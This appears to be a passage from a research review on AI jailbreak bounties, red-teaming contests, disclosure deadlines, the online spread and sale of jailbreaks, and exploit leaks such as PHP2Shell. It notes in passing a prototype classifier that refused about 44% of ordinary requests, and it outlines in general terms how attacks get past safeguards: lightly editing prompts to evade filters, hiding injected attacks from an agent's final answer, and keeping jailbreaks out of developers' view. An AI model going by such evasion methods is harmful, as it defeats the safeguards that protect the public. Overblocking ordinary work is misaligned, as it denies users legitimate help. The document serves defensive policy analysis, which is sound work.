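*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a closed bounty in which Anthropic tested its first safety classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They tried to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). It paid out $95,000, but none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

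In February 2025, Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and paid the four a total of $55,000.

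The public found in a week what selected testers had missed in two months, but this is weak evidence that open challenges work better. The bounty's prototype was hard to break partly because it refused so many requests, including about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it barely usable. The version in the public challenge refused far less. Participants in the challenge also got an immediate verdict from an automated grader, while the bounty's testers mostly got one retry after feedback.

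The two results also differ by only one jailbreak. If the bounty's testers had found universal jailbreaks at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The effects of money and time can't be separated in the challenge, because Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and the first success came on the sixth.

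Anthropic later ran bounties on several newer systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 prompts against an older design, and four of them answered all eight questions. Against the final system they found one in about 198,000 prompts, and it did not answer all eight. *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents this as the best result of any system tested, but that ranking rests on a single discovery. If the final system were as weak as the older one, testers would still find at most one in that many prompts about 12% of the time, assuming that each prompt has the same independent chance of success.

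According to a footnote in the same paper, the bounty produced no universal jailbreak for one intermediate system, but experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty produces no jailbreaks, the developer learns something about how hard the system is to break, but can't conclude that nobody can break it.

### Open competitions

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, held one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by leaking private data or making a forbidden purchase. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed repeatedly.

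A second competition, in late 2025, focused on prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final answer from revealing the attack. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, so these rates probably overstate the danger outside the contest.

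| Exercise | Participants | Effort | Prize money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's closed bounty | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | $95,000 paid | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | One universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan agent competition, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 pool | Over 62,000 successes |
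| Gray Swan prompt injection competition, late 2025 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | $40,000 pool | 8,648 successes |
| Anthropic's bounty on its final system | Not given | About 1,736 hours | Not given | No universal jailbreak |

The competitions paid less than $5 per success, while Anthropic offered $20,000 for one universal jailbreak. These amounts aren't directly comparable because the two kinds of event reward different things. Gray Swan's 2025 event gave prizes for speed and the number of successes, which encourages people to repeat a trick that works. In the later competition, successes kept rising in step with attempts, but Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so many of the 8,648 successes may be small variations on the same attack.

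Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, suggest something similar. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with relevant PhDs submitted only 110 attacks, and 16 of those exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. A rule that deters one expert may therefore do more damage than one that deters a hundred casual participants, though the loss would barely show in a count of participants.

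The 2026 programmes have so far published more announcements than results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the prompt injection contest up to August, and a three-week public bounty on AI agents already in commercial use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get five biology questions answered with a single prompt. When OpenAI doubled the reward in July, it didn't say whether anyone had won. The April terms promised the full reward only to the first finder, which encourages speed but gives a second finder little reason to report a different jailbreak. A developer that wants to know how many ways there are past its safeguards should also pay the second finder for a different jailbreak.

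### Why these are not controlled comparisons

To isolate the effect of a disclosure rule, an organiser would have to change only that rule. These exercises differ in the model, the questions, the prize, the feedback, the skill of the participants and the definition of success. They also define "participant" differently. For its bounty, Anthropic counted people who had sent at least 15 prompts and been blocked at least three times. Its count for the public challenge equals the number who passed the first question, so it may leave out everyone who failed that question.

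The wording of red-teaming instructions may also matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples in the instructions was associated with more successes, while defining the harm was associated with fewer.

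The result on levels of detail is stronger because Feffer and colleagues varied the detail deliberately. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were AI models, and people may react differently. But if wording alone can change the count, comparing Anthropic's bounty with a Gray Swan contest can't isolate the effect of an NDA or open entry.

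A better test would not be difficult to run. A developer with 800 applicants could accept 400 and randomly assign half of them to terms that allow publication after a fix. The other half would sign the usual NDA, and both groups would attack the same system for the same rewards. Because some people might refuse the NDA, the developer would have to count refusals as well as jailbreaks.

### People who find exploits but don't report them

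Contests provide little evidence about whether people choose to report exploits, because the organiser records every attempt and learns of an exploit even if the finder would have preferred to keep it secret. Outside contests, researchers who stay silent leave no record, so it is hard to measure how many were deterred.

Some of the clearest figures on legal fear come from a 2016 survey of security researchers about ordinary software, published by a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. In the survey, 60% said the threat of legal action was a reason not to work with a company on disclosure. Yet 92% generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, so this fear did not usually stop them. Only 15% expected a bounty, while 70% expected regular communication about the flaw, so a company's silence may disappoint more researchers than the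 lack of a reward. The survey may understate legal fear, because people frightened enough to hide a finding may also avoid surveys about disclosure.

There is less evidence about AI researchers, and it is more indirect. The unreported bypasses in Happe and Cito's audit are probably the best evidence, but the audit can't show whether researchers didn't report them because they feared a lawsuit or because they expected no answer. Longpre and colleagues found that people struggle to find the right channel, but didn't report how many give up.

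The rest of the evidence is mostly anecdote, such as Barton-Cooper's unanswered email to xAI, or opinion, such as Moussouris's objection to NDAs. These accounts make deterrence plausible, but they can't be used to calculate how many exploits go unreported.

There is firmer evidence that account bans make exploits harder to find. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing. Bans like this help prevent misuse, but an independent researcher without an exemption would probably also be banned before having anything to report.

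### Whether publicity speeds up patches

Some statistical evidence from ordinary software supports Schneier's argument that companies fix flaws faster under public pressure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq, to study how disclosure changed the time software companies took to release a patch. Disclosure made a company 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The same team published a later journal paper on the question, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

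An effect of 29 days is large compared with a 90-day embargo, but the flaws that became public were not a random sample. Finders may be more likely to publish when a company is slow, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. They may also publish the flaws that are easiest to understand, which companies might have fixed quickly anyway. Arora and colleagues found that companies patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The second finding fits the idea that a trusted coordinator helps, although CERT/CC may have taken on the more important cases.

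The data are also old. The blog Shape of Code (2016), which replotted them, dates them to 2001–2003, before most companies had bug bounties or a standard process for private reports. A company that ignored private reports in 2002 had more room to speed up its fixes than one that now has a team to handle them.

### How fast developers repair AI systems

For AI, there are only individual cases, not records like those Arora and colleagues used. In July 2025, US government testers at CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also fixed a flaw in its agents four days after the security firm Zenity reported it, according to SecurityWeek. In August 2025, the security company Aurascape reported a way around the safeguards of a ChatGPT feature, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks.

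These repairs were fast, and none required the pressure of publication. But all three accounts come from OpenAI or from news of a finder's success, and such sources have little reason to publicise a report that went unresolved for months. The finders were a government body and two security companies, which a developer is less likely to ignore than a hobbyist. The flaws also involved software around the model, which a programmer can often fix by changing a specific piece of code. These cases show how fast one developer can act on a report it takes seriously, but they don't show how long the average jailbreak lasts.

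CAISI's case also shows why finders want to demonstrate an exploit before reporting it. Its testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using the two flaws. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself and succeeded about half the time. If they had stopped at the first stage, OpenAI could reasonably have given their report low priority.

Jailbreaks of the model itself usually take longer to fix. Anthropic needed nearly three weeks for Fable 5's new classifier, even though the US government was waiting. The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025, with roughly weekly meetings and more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led to product changes, and others led to more classifier training. A single repair time would be misleading here because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards gradually while the testers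 kept finding new ways through.

### Learning from a few examples

A developer that receives one jailbreak wants to block others like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this. They had a language model write many jailbreaks similar to an example, then trained a classifier on the results. With one example of each type of jailbreak, their best method cut the success rate more than 240-fold for jailbreaks of the same types and more than 15-fold for variants that differed more from the examples.

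This is a strong argument for reporting, because even a single example can help a defender a lot, but a weaker one for publishing, since the developer can train on a private report just as well. The experiment used a fixed collection of jailbreaks. Real attackers would change their method when it stopped working, so the benefit would probably shrink with time.

Some attacks require a new design rather than more examples. Anthropic's older system checked the question with one classifier and the answer with another, so it could miss an answer that looked harmful only when read with the question. After testers exploited this, Anthropic built a classifier that reads both together. In the bounties, testers then found high-risk jailbreaks about half as often per prompt as before. The reports evidently helped Anthropic see a general weakness that blocking one prompt would not have fixed.

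Training on shared examples works best if every affected developer receives them, but Gray Swan shares only some of its data that widely. Each developer that took part in the prompt injection contest got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes got everything. The public got 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models. Restricting access limits misuse, but Anthropic may not receive an attack on Google's model that also works on its own. This gap matters in practice because some attack strategies work on several families of models, as Dziemian and colleagues found.

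### What happened when companies got a stronger bug-finder

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than public ones at finding software flaws. Mosk asked whether the companies in this programme, Project Glasswing, then found more flaws and still fixed them promptly, and how outside researchers responded. The study shows what happens to reporting and repair when finding flaws suddenly becomes much easier, but it doesn't test a disclosure rule.

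Mosk compared disclosures at 13 Glasswing firms with those at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models, over the six months before and after the launch. The method compares growth rates, so if disclosures had tripled at the Glasswing firms and risen by half at the Chinese ones, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling. The actual estimate was an increase of about 120%, or roughly 36 more disclosed flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level.

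The estimate was much smaller, about 40% and only weakly significant, when Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. That comparison ended in May because Anthropic expanded the programme in June and some of the 26 may have joined. The effect measured against Chinese firms also started smaller, at about 27% in the first month and 68% in the second, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference. Still, 40% over two months is a safer figure for anyone who doubts that Chinese firms are a fair comparison.

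That doubt is reasonable. Even the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name disclosed about five flaws a month per firm before the launch, compared with 29 per Glasswing firm. The Chinese firms also work under China's stricter disclosure law and have Chinese AI models of their own. Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms for their importance, and 13 firms is a small sample. Mosk found no sign that the two groups were already drifting apart before the programme began, which makes the comparison more credible but doesn't remove these differences.

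The number of flaws that firms found in their own products rose from about four to 32 per firm each month, which is the most direct sign that Mythos helped. But these flaws accounted for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had no credited finds in 2024. Mosk doesn't establish what led them to report flaws. They had no access to Mythos, but they may have been using public AI models.

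By contrast, established outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products after the launch than researchers who had not worked on them, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. They seem to have moved to software where they didn't have to compete with Mythos, although some of the decline may have begun before the launch. If they did move for that reason, giving a powerful tool only to large firms also helped other firms a little, because experienced bug hunters started working on their products.

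Fixing did not slow down among the flaws that became public. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the companies concerned, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. However, this measure leaves out flaws that firms have found but not yet disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the extra disclosures came to only about 470 a month across the 13 firms. The two figures don't cover exactly the same organisations or kinds of flaw, but the gap is large enough to suggest a long queue. The study also can't show whether users installed the patches. (Whether attackers used the extra disclosures is a separate question.)

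### Deadlines when reports outrun maintainers

Large firms can hire people to work through such a queue, but much software depends on free code that a few volunteers maintain. From January 2027, Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws will apply to these volunteers too. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out what happens before and after that deadline.

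Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw to a small project on 4 January 2027. If the maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator, but the 3 February deadline stays in place. If they are making progress and ask for more time, they may get another 14 days. If they release a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then but would normally wait until 19 February to publish the full technical details, so users have time to update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target falls to seven days, which may be extended by seven more.

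The policy is less clear about a flaw that is still unpatched at the deadline. Anthropic aims to "share details publicly with defenders", but attackers can also read anything public, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy how much detail it would release. This uncertainty matters most for volunteers who have tried and failed to fix the flaw.

Anthropic also tries to make its reports easier to handle. A human researcher generally confirms each finding, and Anthropic labels reports that come from AI and includes a suggested patch where it can. Some people who use AI to look for flaws are less careful. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty. The bounty had attracted more reports, but the maintainers had spent too much time on worthless ones, many of them written with AI.

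Anthropic promises not to send one project a large number of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. This is considerate, but it weakens the deadline. If Claude finds 60 serious flaws in a project whose maintainers can take five a week, the last batch arrives 11 weeks after the first, and its 30-day deadline falls on day 107, later than the 90 days Anthropic allows now. Anthropic shortened its deadlines because of the risk of rediscovery, but that risk applies just as much to flaws waiting to be sent, which the maintainers don't yet know about and can't start to fix.

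## How exploits circulate after publication or removal

Once a disclosure deadline passes and the details of an exploit come out, readers copy the exploit, change it and post it elsewhere, often where the original host cannot remove it. The most detailed counts of how jailbreaks spread date from 2023, when most jailbreaks were long prompts that people pasted into ChatGPT. Nobody has measured the effect of removing jailbreaks nearly as well, and the best comparison comes from police action against websites that sell cyberattacks.

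### Where jailbreaks spread in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by the tags users had given their own posts, such as "jailbreak" or "bypass". They found 1,405, about 9% of the total. Three people then separately labelled a sample of 400 prompts, with almost perfect agreement (0.925).

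Of the 803 accounts that posted at least one jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. A ban on one forum would probably do little to stop such users, who already used several servers.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, chiefly FlowGPT, where users could publish prompts and vote on them. The size of this shift depends on what counts as a jailbreak. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed a version of the same data. Of 2,674 distinct entries labelled as jailbreaks, they confirmed only about 900 as universal. They removed 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT,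 because they were role-playing stories written for a single purpose, often to get explicit content. Much of the apparent move to websites may therefore have been growth in erotic role-play.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by how closely their wording matched. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. They suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest. That is plausible, but a family with more members will tend to cover more accounts and more days even if its prompts work no better.

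New jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to post it publicly, where developers might notice it. Researchers also sometimes delay publication, but they do so to give developers time to fix the flaw.

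Jailbreaks can stay online long after they stop working, so Shen and colleagues also tested some. Five prompts got answers to at least 95% of forbidden questions from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the tested prompts fell below a 10% success rate. However, changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. A host that deletes exact copies of known jailbreaks would likewise miss lightly edited ones.

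### How a few prompts come to dominate

Piet and colleagues studied how the mix of jailbreaks in use changes over time. AI developers' records could show this but are private, so the researchers used JailbreakChat, a website where users voted prompts up or down based on whether they worked. They recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site made between February and December 2023. After they removed unsuitable entries, 76 jailbreaks remained.

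The votes are real, apart from estimates for the days between archived copies. The daily use of each jailbreak is simulated. Piet and colleagues assumed that half of users are novices, who pick a prompt in proportion to its total votes, and that half are experienced, who pick one in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. If v is a prompt's net votes and g is their current rate of growth, with negative values counted as zero, the chance that a simulated user picks that prompt is:

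chance = ½ × (v ÷ all prompts' v) + ½ × (g ÷ all prompts' g)

Suppose three prompts have 300, 150 and 50 votes, and gain 0, 5 and 15 more today. The first has 60% of the votes but none of the growth, so its chance is 30%. The second gets 27.5%. The third has only 10% of the votes but 75% of the growth, so it leads with 42.5%.

The researchers drew ten jailbreaks a day in the simulation, and a few prompts took turns dominating the results. This is partly because the model assumes that people choose what is already popular. The votes may also exaggerate the effect, since the site listed the most popular prompts first and people are more likely to try, and vote for, what they see at the top. The simulation is a reasonable guess at how prompts rise and fall in popularity, but it can't show what share of real jailbreak attempts used the leading prompt.

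About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the finished dataset come from this simulation, and the other 900 are the relabelled posts from Shen and colleagues' project. Piet and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks in nearly 20,000 real requests to a public chatbot and found 54, or about three per thousand. They checked by hand only the requests that had led a test model to give a toxic answer, so they would have missed jailbreaks that failed.

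The slow turnover helps defenders. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, so real attackers would be harder to catch.

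Jailbreaks have not clearly become more sophisticated as they spread. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than two million real conversations, including some from jailbreaking communities, and found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. This is consistent with amateurs reusing other people's prompts.

### Where Reddit's jailbreakers went

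Shen and colleagues recorded about 13,500 members in r/ChatGPTJailbreak in 2023. PiunikaWeb put the number at more than 229,000 by the time Reddit banned the subreddit in December 2025. There are anecdotes about a move to Discord, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many members joined a new community, gave up or read jailbreaks somewhere else.

The closest thing to an overview of the alternatives comes from Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across social platforms. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports, citing the company's researcher Ryan Aliapoulios, that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They also use X to advertise and to link to the other sites, though Aliapoulios called this last point more of a subjective impression than a finding from data. The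 article doesn't compare activity before and after the Reddit ban. Discord was already a major source in 2023, so its importance today can't be attributed to the ban.

If many members moved to Discord, the effects would probably be mixed. Beginners are less likely to stumble on a working jailbreak in a server that requires an invitation. Outside researchers are also less likely to find it, and the family that took 142 days to reach Reddit shows how long a jailbreak can stay out of public view. Developers may still see it, because anyone who uses it on a hosted model has to send it to them.

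One precedent dates from 2016, when Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its section for services that attack websites for a fee and banned their advertisements. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers scattered to Discord and Telegram channels, most of which promoted only one service each, and that no central meeting place replaced the forum. But police were still trying to shut down the trade six years later.

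### What police takedowns achieved

These services, known as booters, sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks on websites and home connections. They cost as little as a few dollars a month and take almost no skill to use, and many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Vu and colleagues studied what was then the largest international operation against booters.

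In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. American and British police also arrested several suspected operators. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and police bought search advertisements telling people that the attacks were illegal. A second wave of seizures followed in May 2023.

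Police redirected the seized addresses to a page run by the researchers, who could then count everyone who still tried to visit. The researchers used a commercial web-analytics service to estimate traffic to other booters. Their data on attacks came from four sources: two networks of decoy computers, a network security company's alerts, and the figures that booters publish about themselves.

| | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 |
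|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that came back | 25 | All 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Visits to the replacement sites | 80–90% below the old sites' level | Very few |
| Volume of attacks | 20–40% lower for about six weeks | No clear change |

Returning quickly did not bring the customers back. Most replacement sites had almost the same name as the old ones and announced their new addresses on Telegram, but they attracted only a fraction of the visitors. Three quarters of the internet addresses that reached the researchers' page had tried only one seized booter, which suggests that many customers didn't know of several alternatives. (The count is rough, since one person can use several addresses.)

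To separate the takedown's effect from ordinary variation, Vu and colleagues fitted a model that predicts weekly attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, then estimated how far the actual numbers departed from the prediction. For one network of decoys, the first wave had a coefficient of −0.50, which means the expected number of attacks was multiplied by e^(−0.50), or about 0.61, a fall of 39%. The same calculation on the security company's data gives a fall of about 16% in the type of attack that booters mostly sell.

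The police action may not have caused all of that drop. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets show a significant decline in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, although the seized booters had not regained their customers. Two booters that together accounted for over half of the self-reported attacks had survived both waves, and new, smaller ones had opened.

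The operation had some lasting effects. Of the booters seized in the first wave, 23 never returned, and at least two operators openly gave up and tried to sell their code or find other work. On Hack Forums, people became less likely to claim that booters were legal and more worried about arrest. An earlier British campaign of search advertisements had stopped the growth of attacks on British targets for about six months, for a few thousand pounds. That compares well with the six weeks achieved by the large international operation, though the two campaigns had different aims and took place in different years.

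### How far the comparison applies to jailbreaks

The closest parallel with booters is the loss of visitors. Like a booter's customers, regular users of a banned forum have to find its replacement, and many probably won't bother. A ban can therefore reduce casual sharing even if the most committed members reopen the forum the next day. But the booter attacks persisted, so a smaller audience does not necessarily mean less harm.

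A jailbreak is much easier to replace than a booter, though, because it is a piece of text that anyone can save before it disappears. A booter needs servers, a way to take payments and someone to keep it running. Police also arrested booter operators, and fear of arrest may explain why almost half of the services in the first wave stayed closed. Sharing a jailbreak is usually legal, so Reddit couldn't give people much reason to stop by taking away their meeting place.

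If a developer blocks a jailbreak within two weeks, a removal that delays its spread by two weeks may prevent most of the misuse. The same delay achieves far less for an open-weight model, because the jailbreak will still work whenever people find it.

Booter operators advertise their services as tools for testing a website's resilience, but people use them mostly for illegal attacks, so shutting them down removes little of value. When a host bans a forum, useful discussion is also lost, which a comparison based only on attack numbers would leave out.

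### What criminals do with jailbroken models

The harm from circulation depends on who picks up the jailbreaks. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for evidence in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A search for AI-related terms returned 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers closely analysed 3,203 of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

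The researchers conclude that the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors is "overstated". Forum users were fascinated by "dark AI" services such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but they mostly asked for free access and speculated about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using these services to learn hacking or build working tools. When the people behind one well-publicised service closed it, they admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that a well-known jailbreak would work as well or better.

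Hughes and colleagues offer two main reasons for the lack of success. Beginners in cybercrime don't need to write much code, because they can buy or copy scripts that already work. They also join forums for company and status, which a chatbot doesn't provide. People who could already program did find AI useful, but mostly for routine coding that a model will do without a jailbreak. The clearest changes were in businesses that were already automated, such as filling websites with junk text to attract advertising, and running fake social media accounts and romance scams.

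The study also contains some of the best evidence that safeguards matter even when people can get past them. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main commercial models were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. In 2023, one prompt that Shen and colleagues tested had stayed effective for months. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, since one comes from complaints and the other from a test, but they suggest that published jailbreaks for hosted models now stop working much sooner. Some users turned to jailbreaks for open models, which don't expire, and accepted slower and weaker answers.

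In the 2026 data, jailbreaks had become more elaborate, and some users combined several models to get around a refusal. Forum users had also widely adopted Claude for coding, but mostly for ordinary programming connected with their businesses. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. The additional data end only a month after the release of Claude Fable 5, so they provide little evidence about models with its hacking abilities.

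The study's main limitation is that it covers only forums open to anyone. Organised gangs and government hackers are more likely to talk in private, and anyone who has found a profitable use for a jailbreak has a good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that criminals on these forums normally sell guides and tools as soon as a method works, so a real breakthrough should have left traces. This argument is fair for beginners and small-scale crime but weaker for skilled attackers. It doesn't apply to biological weapons, where one successful user could matter more than thousands who fail.

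### Jailbreaks for sale and documented misuse

People try to sell jailbreaks. The *Flash Report* by ZeroFox, a security company that monitors criminal forums, describes offers and discussions from June 2026. One forum user said that cheap jailbreaks were on sale through Telegram channels and bots. A Telegram seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics, and posted the full method with a demonstration.

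ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify its information, and it doesn't report testing any of these jailbreaks. It found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The offers it did find show that sellers expect buyers, but not that the jailbreaks work. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked rise in 2026 in swindlers who pretended to resell access to Claude, so some of the jailbreak sellers may be swindlers too. ZeroFox also sells protection against the threats it describes, which gives it a reason to take the sellers' claims seriously.

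Other evidence of a market is firmer. Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier study that traced 212 services selling access to jailbroken models back to only eight underlying systems. A trade this concentrated should be easier to disrupt than one with hundreds of independent sellers. In 2023, one seller on the cybercrime forums offered to make a nude image of any woman for a dollar, with discounts for larger orders. Such a service harms its victims even if its customers have no technical skill, so the finding about hacking instructors is no reassurance here.

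Political groups have also been interested in jailbreaks. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism before many of the present safeguards existed, examines how the far right uses them. But much misuse needs no jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. The accounts translated and wrote posts for Rybar's social media, and in some cases produced batches of short comments that other accounts then published. There is little reason for a model to refuse to translate a post, so removing every jailbreak from the internet would not have prevented this.

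Hughes and colleagues also discuss an Anthropic report on cyber-espionage groups that used coding assistants, mainly to run existing open-source hacking tools at larger scale. Critics questioned how often this succeeded. The case still suggests that skilled groups may benefit more from AI than the beginners on open forums do, and these groups are the least likely to depend on a jailbreak posted on Reddit.

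### PHP2Shell and the attacks that followed a leak

With ordinary software, researchers can sometimes count the attacks that follow an exploit's release. The usual warnings about releasing exploits are the 2001 worms that Culp cited and the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, but in both cases a patch was available before the disputed code appeared. By contrast, two serious flaws in PHP became known in October 2026 before a patch was available.

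Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They found a set of flaws, together called PHP2Shell, and reported them privately. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password, and they affected versions going back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. After a leak broke the embargo, defenders knew that something was wrong but had no update to install, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

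| Date in October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 | First suspicious request to OffSeq's decoys, about 16 hours before the patch |
| 21 | PHP releases patches, and proof-of-concept code appears |
| 22 | Attempts reach the millions; officials in three countries know of no success |
| 26 | Attacks have succeeded on a researcher's decoys, with no mass exploitation reported |
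| 28 | Reports of 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a US government-linked network |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came days before the patches and that mass activity began shortly after them. These dates don't show whether the first attackers learned of the flaws from the leak or found them independently. A second discovery is quite possible, since AI models had already helped to find the flaws once. Anthropic and Project Zero cite this risk as a reason for shortening their deadlines.

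The cause of the later surge is also unclear. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that the patches and the proof-of-concept code appeared at about the same time. Attackers could have worked from the published code or compared the old and new versions of PHP to see what had changed. News coverage would have attracted more attackers. Removing the proof of concept would have blocked only one of these routes.

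The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of damage. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had counted millions of attempts by 22 October. On the same day, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. Japan's banks had already gone offline, so for a few days fear of an attack probably disrupted more people's lives than the attacks did.

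A much smaller count in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) helps to explain the difference. The security company's decoy servers, which record attacks, logged attempts from just nine internet addresses in 48 hours. One address sent 269 requests in about two minutes, trying different sizes of data. If others worked in the same way, a few thousand attackers could account for a million attempts. OffSeq has far fewer servers than Cloudflare, so it must have missed most of the activity, and its decoys cannot show whether an attack would have worked.

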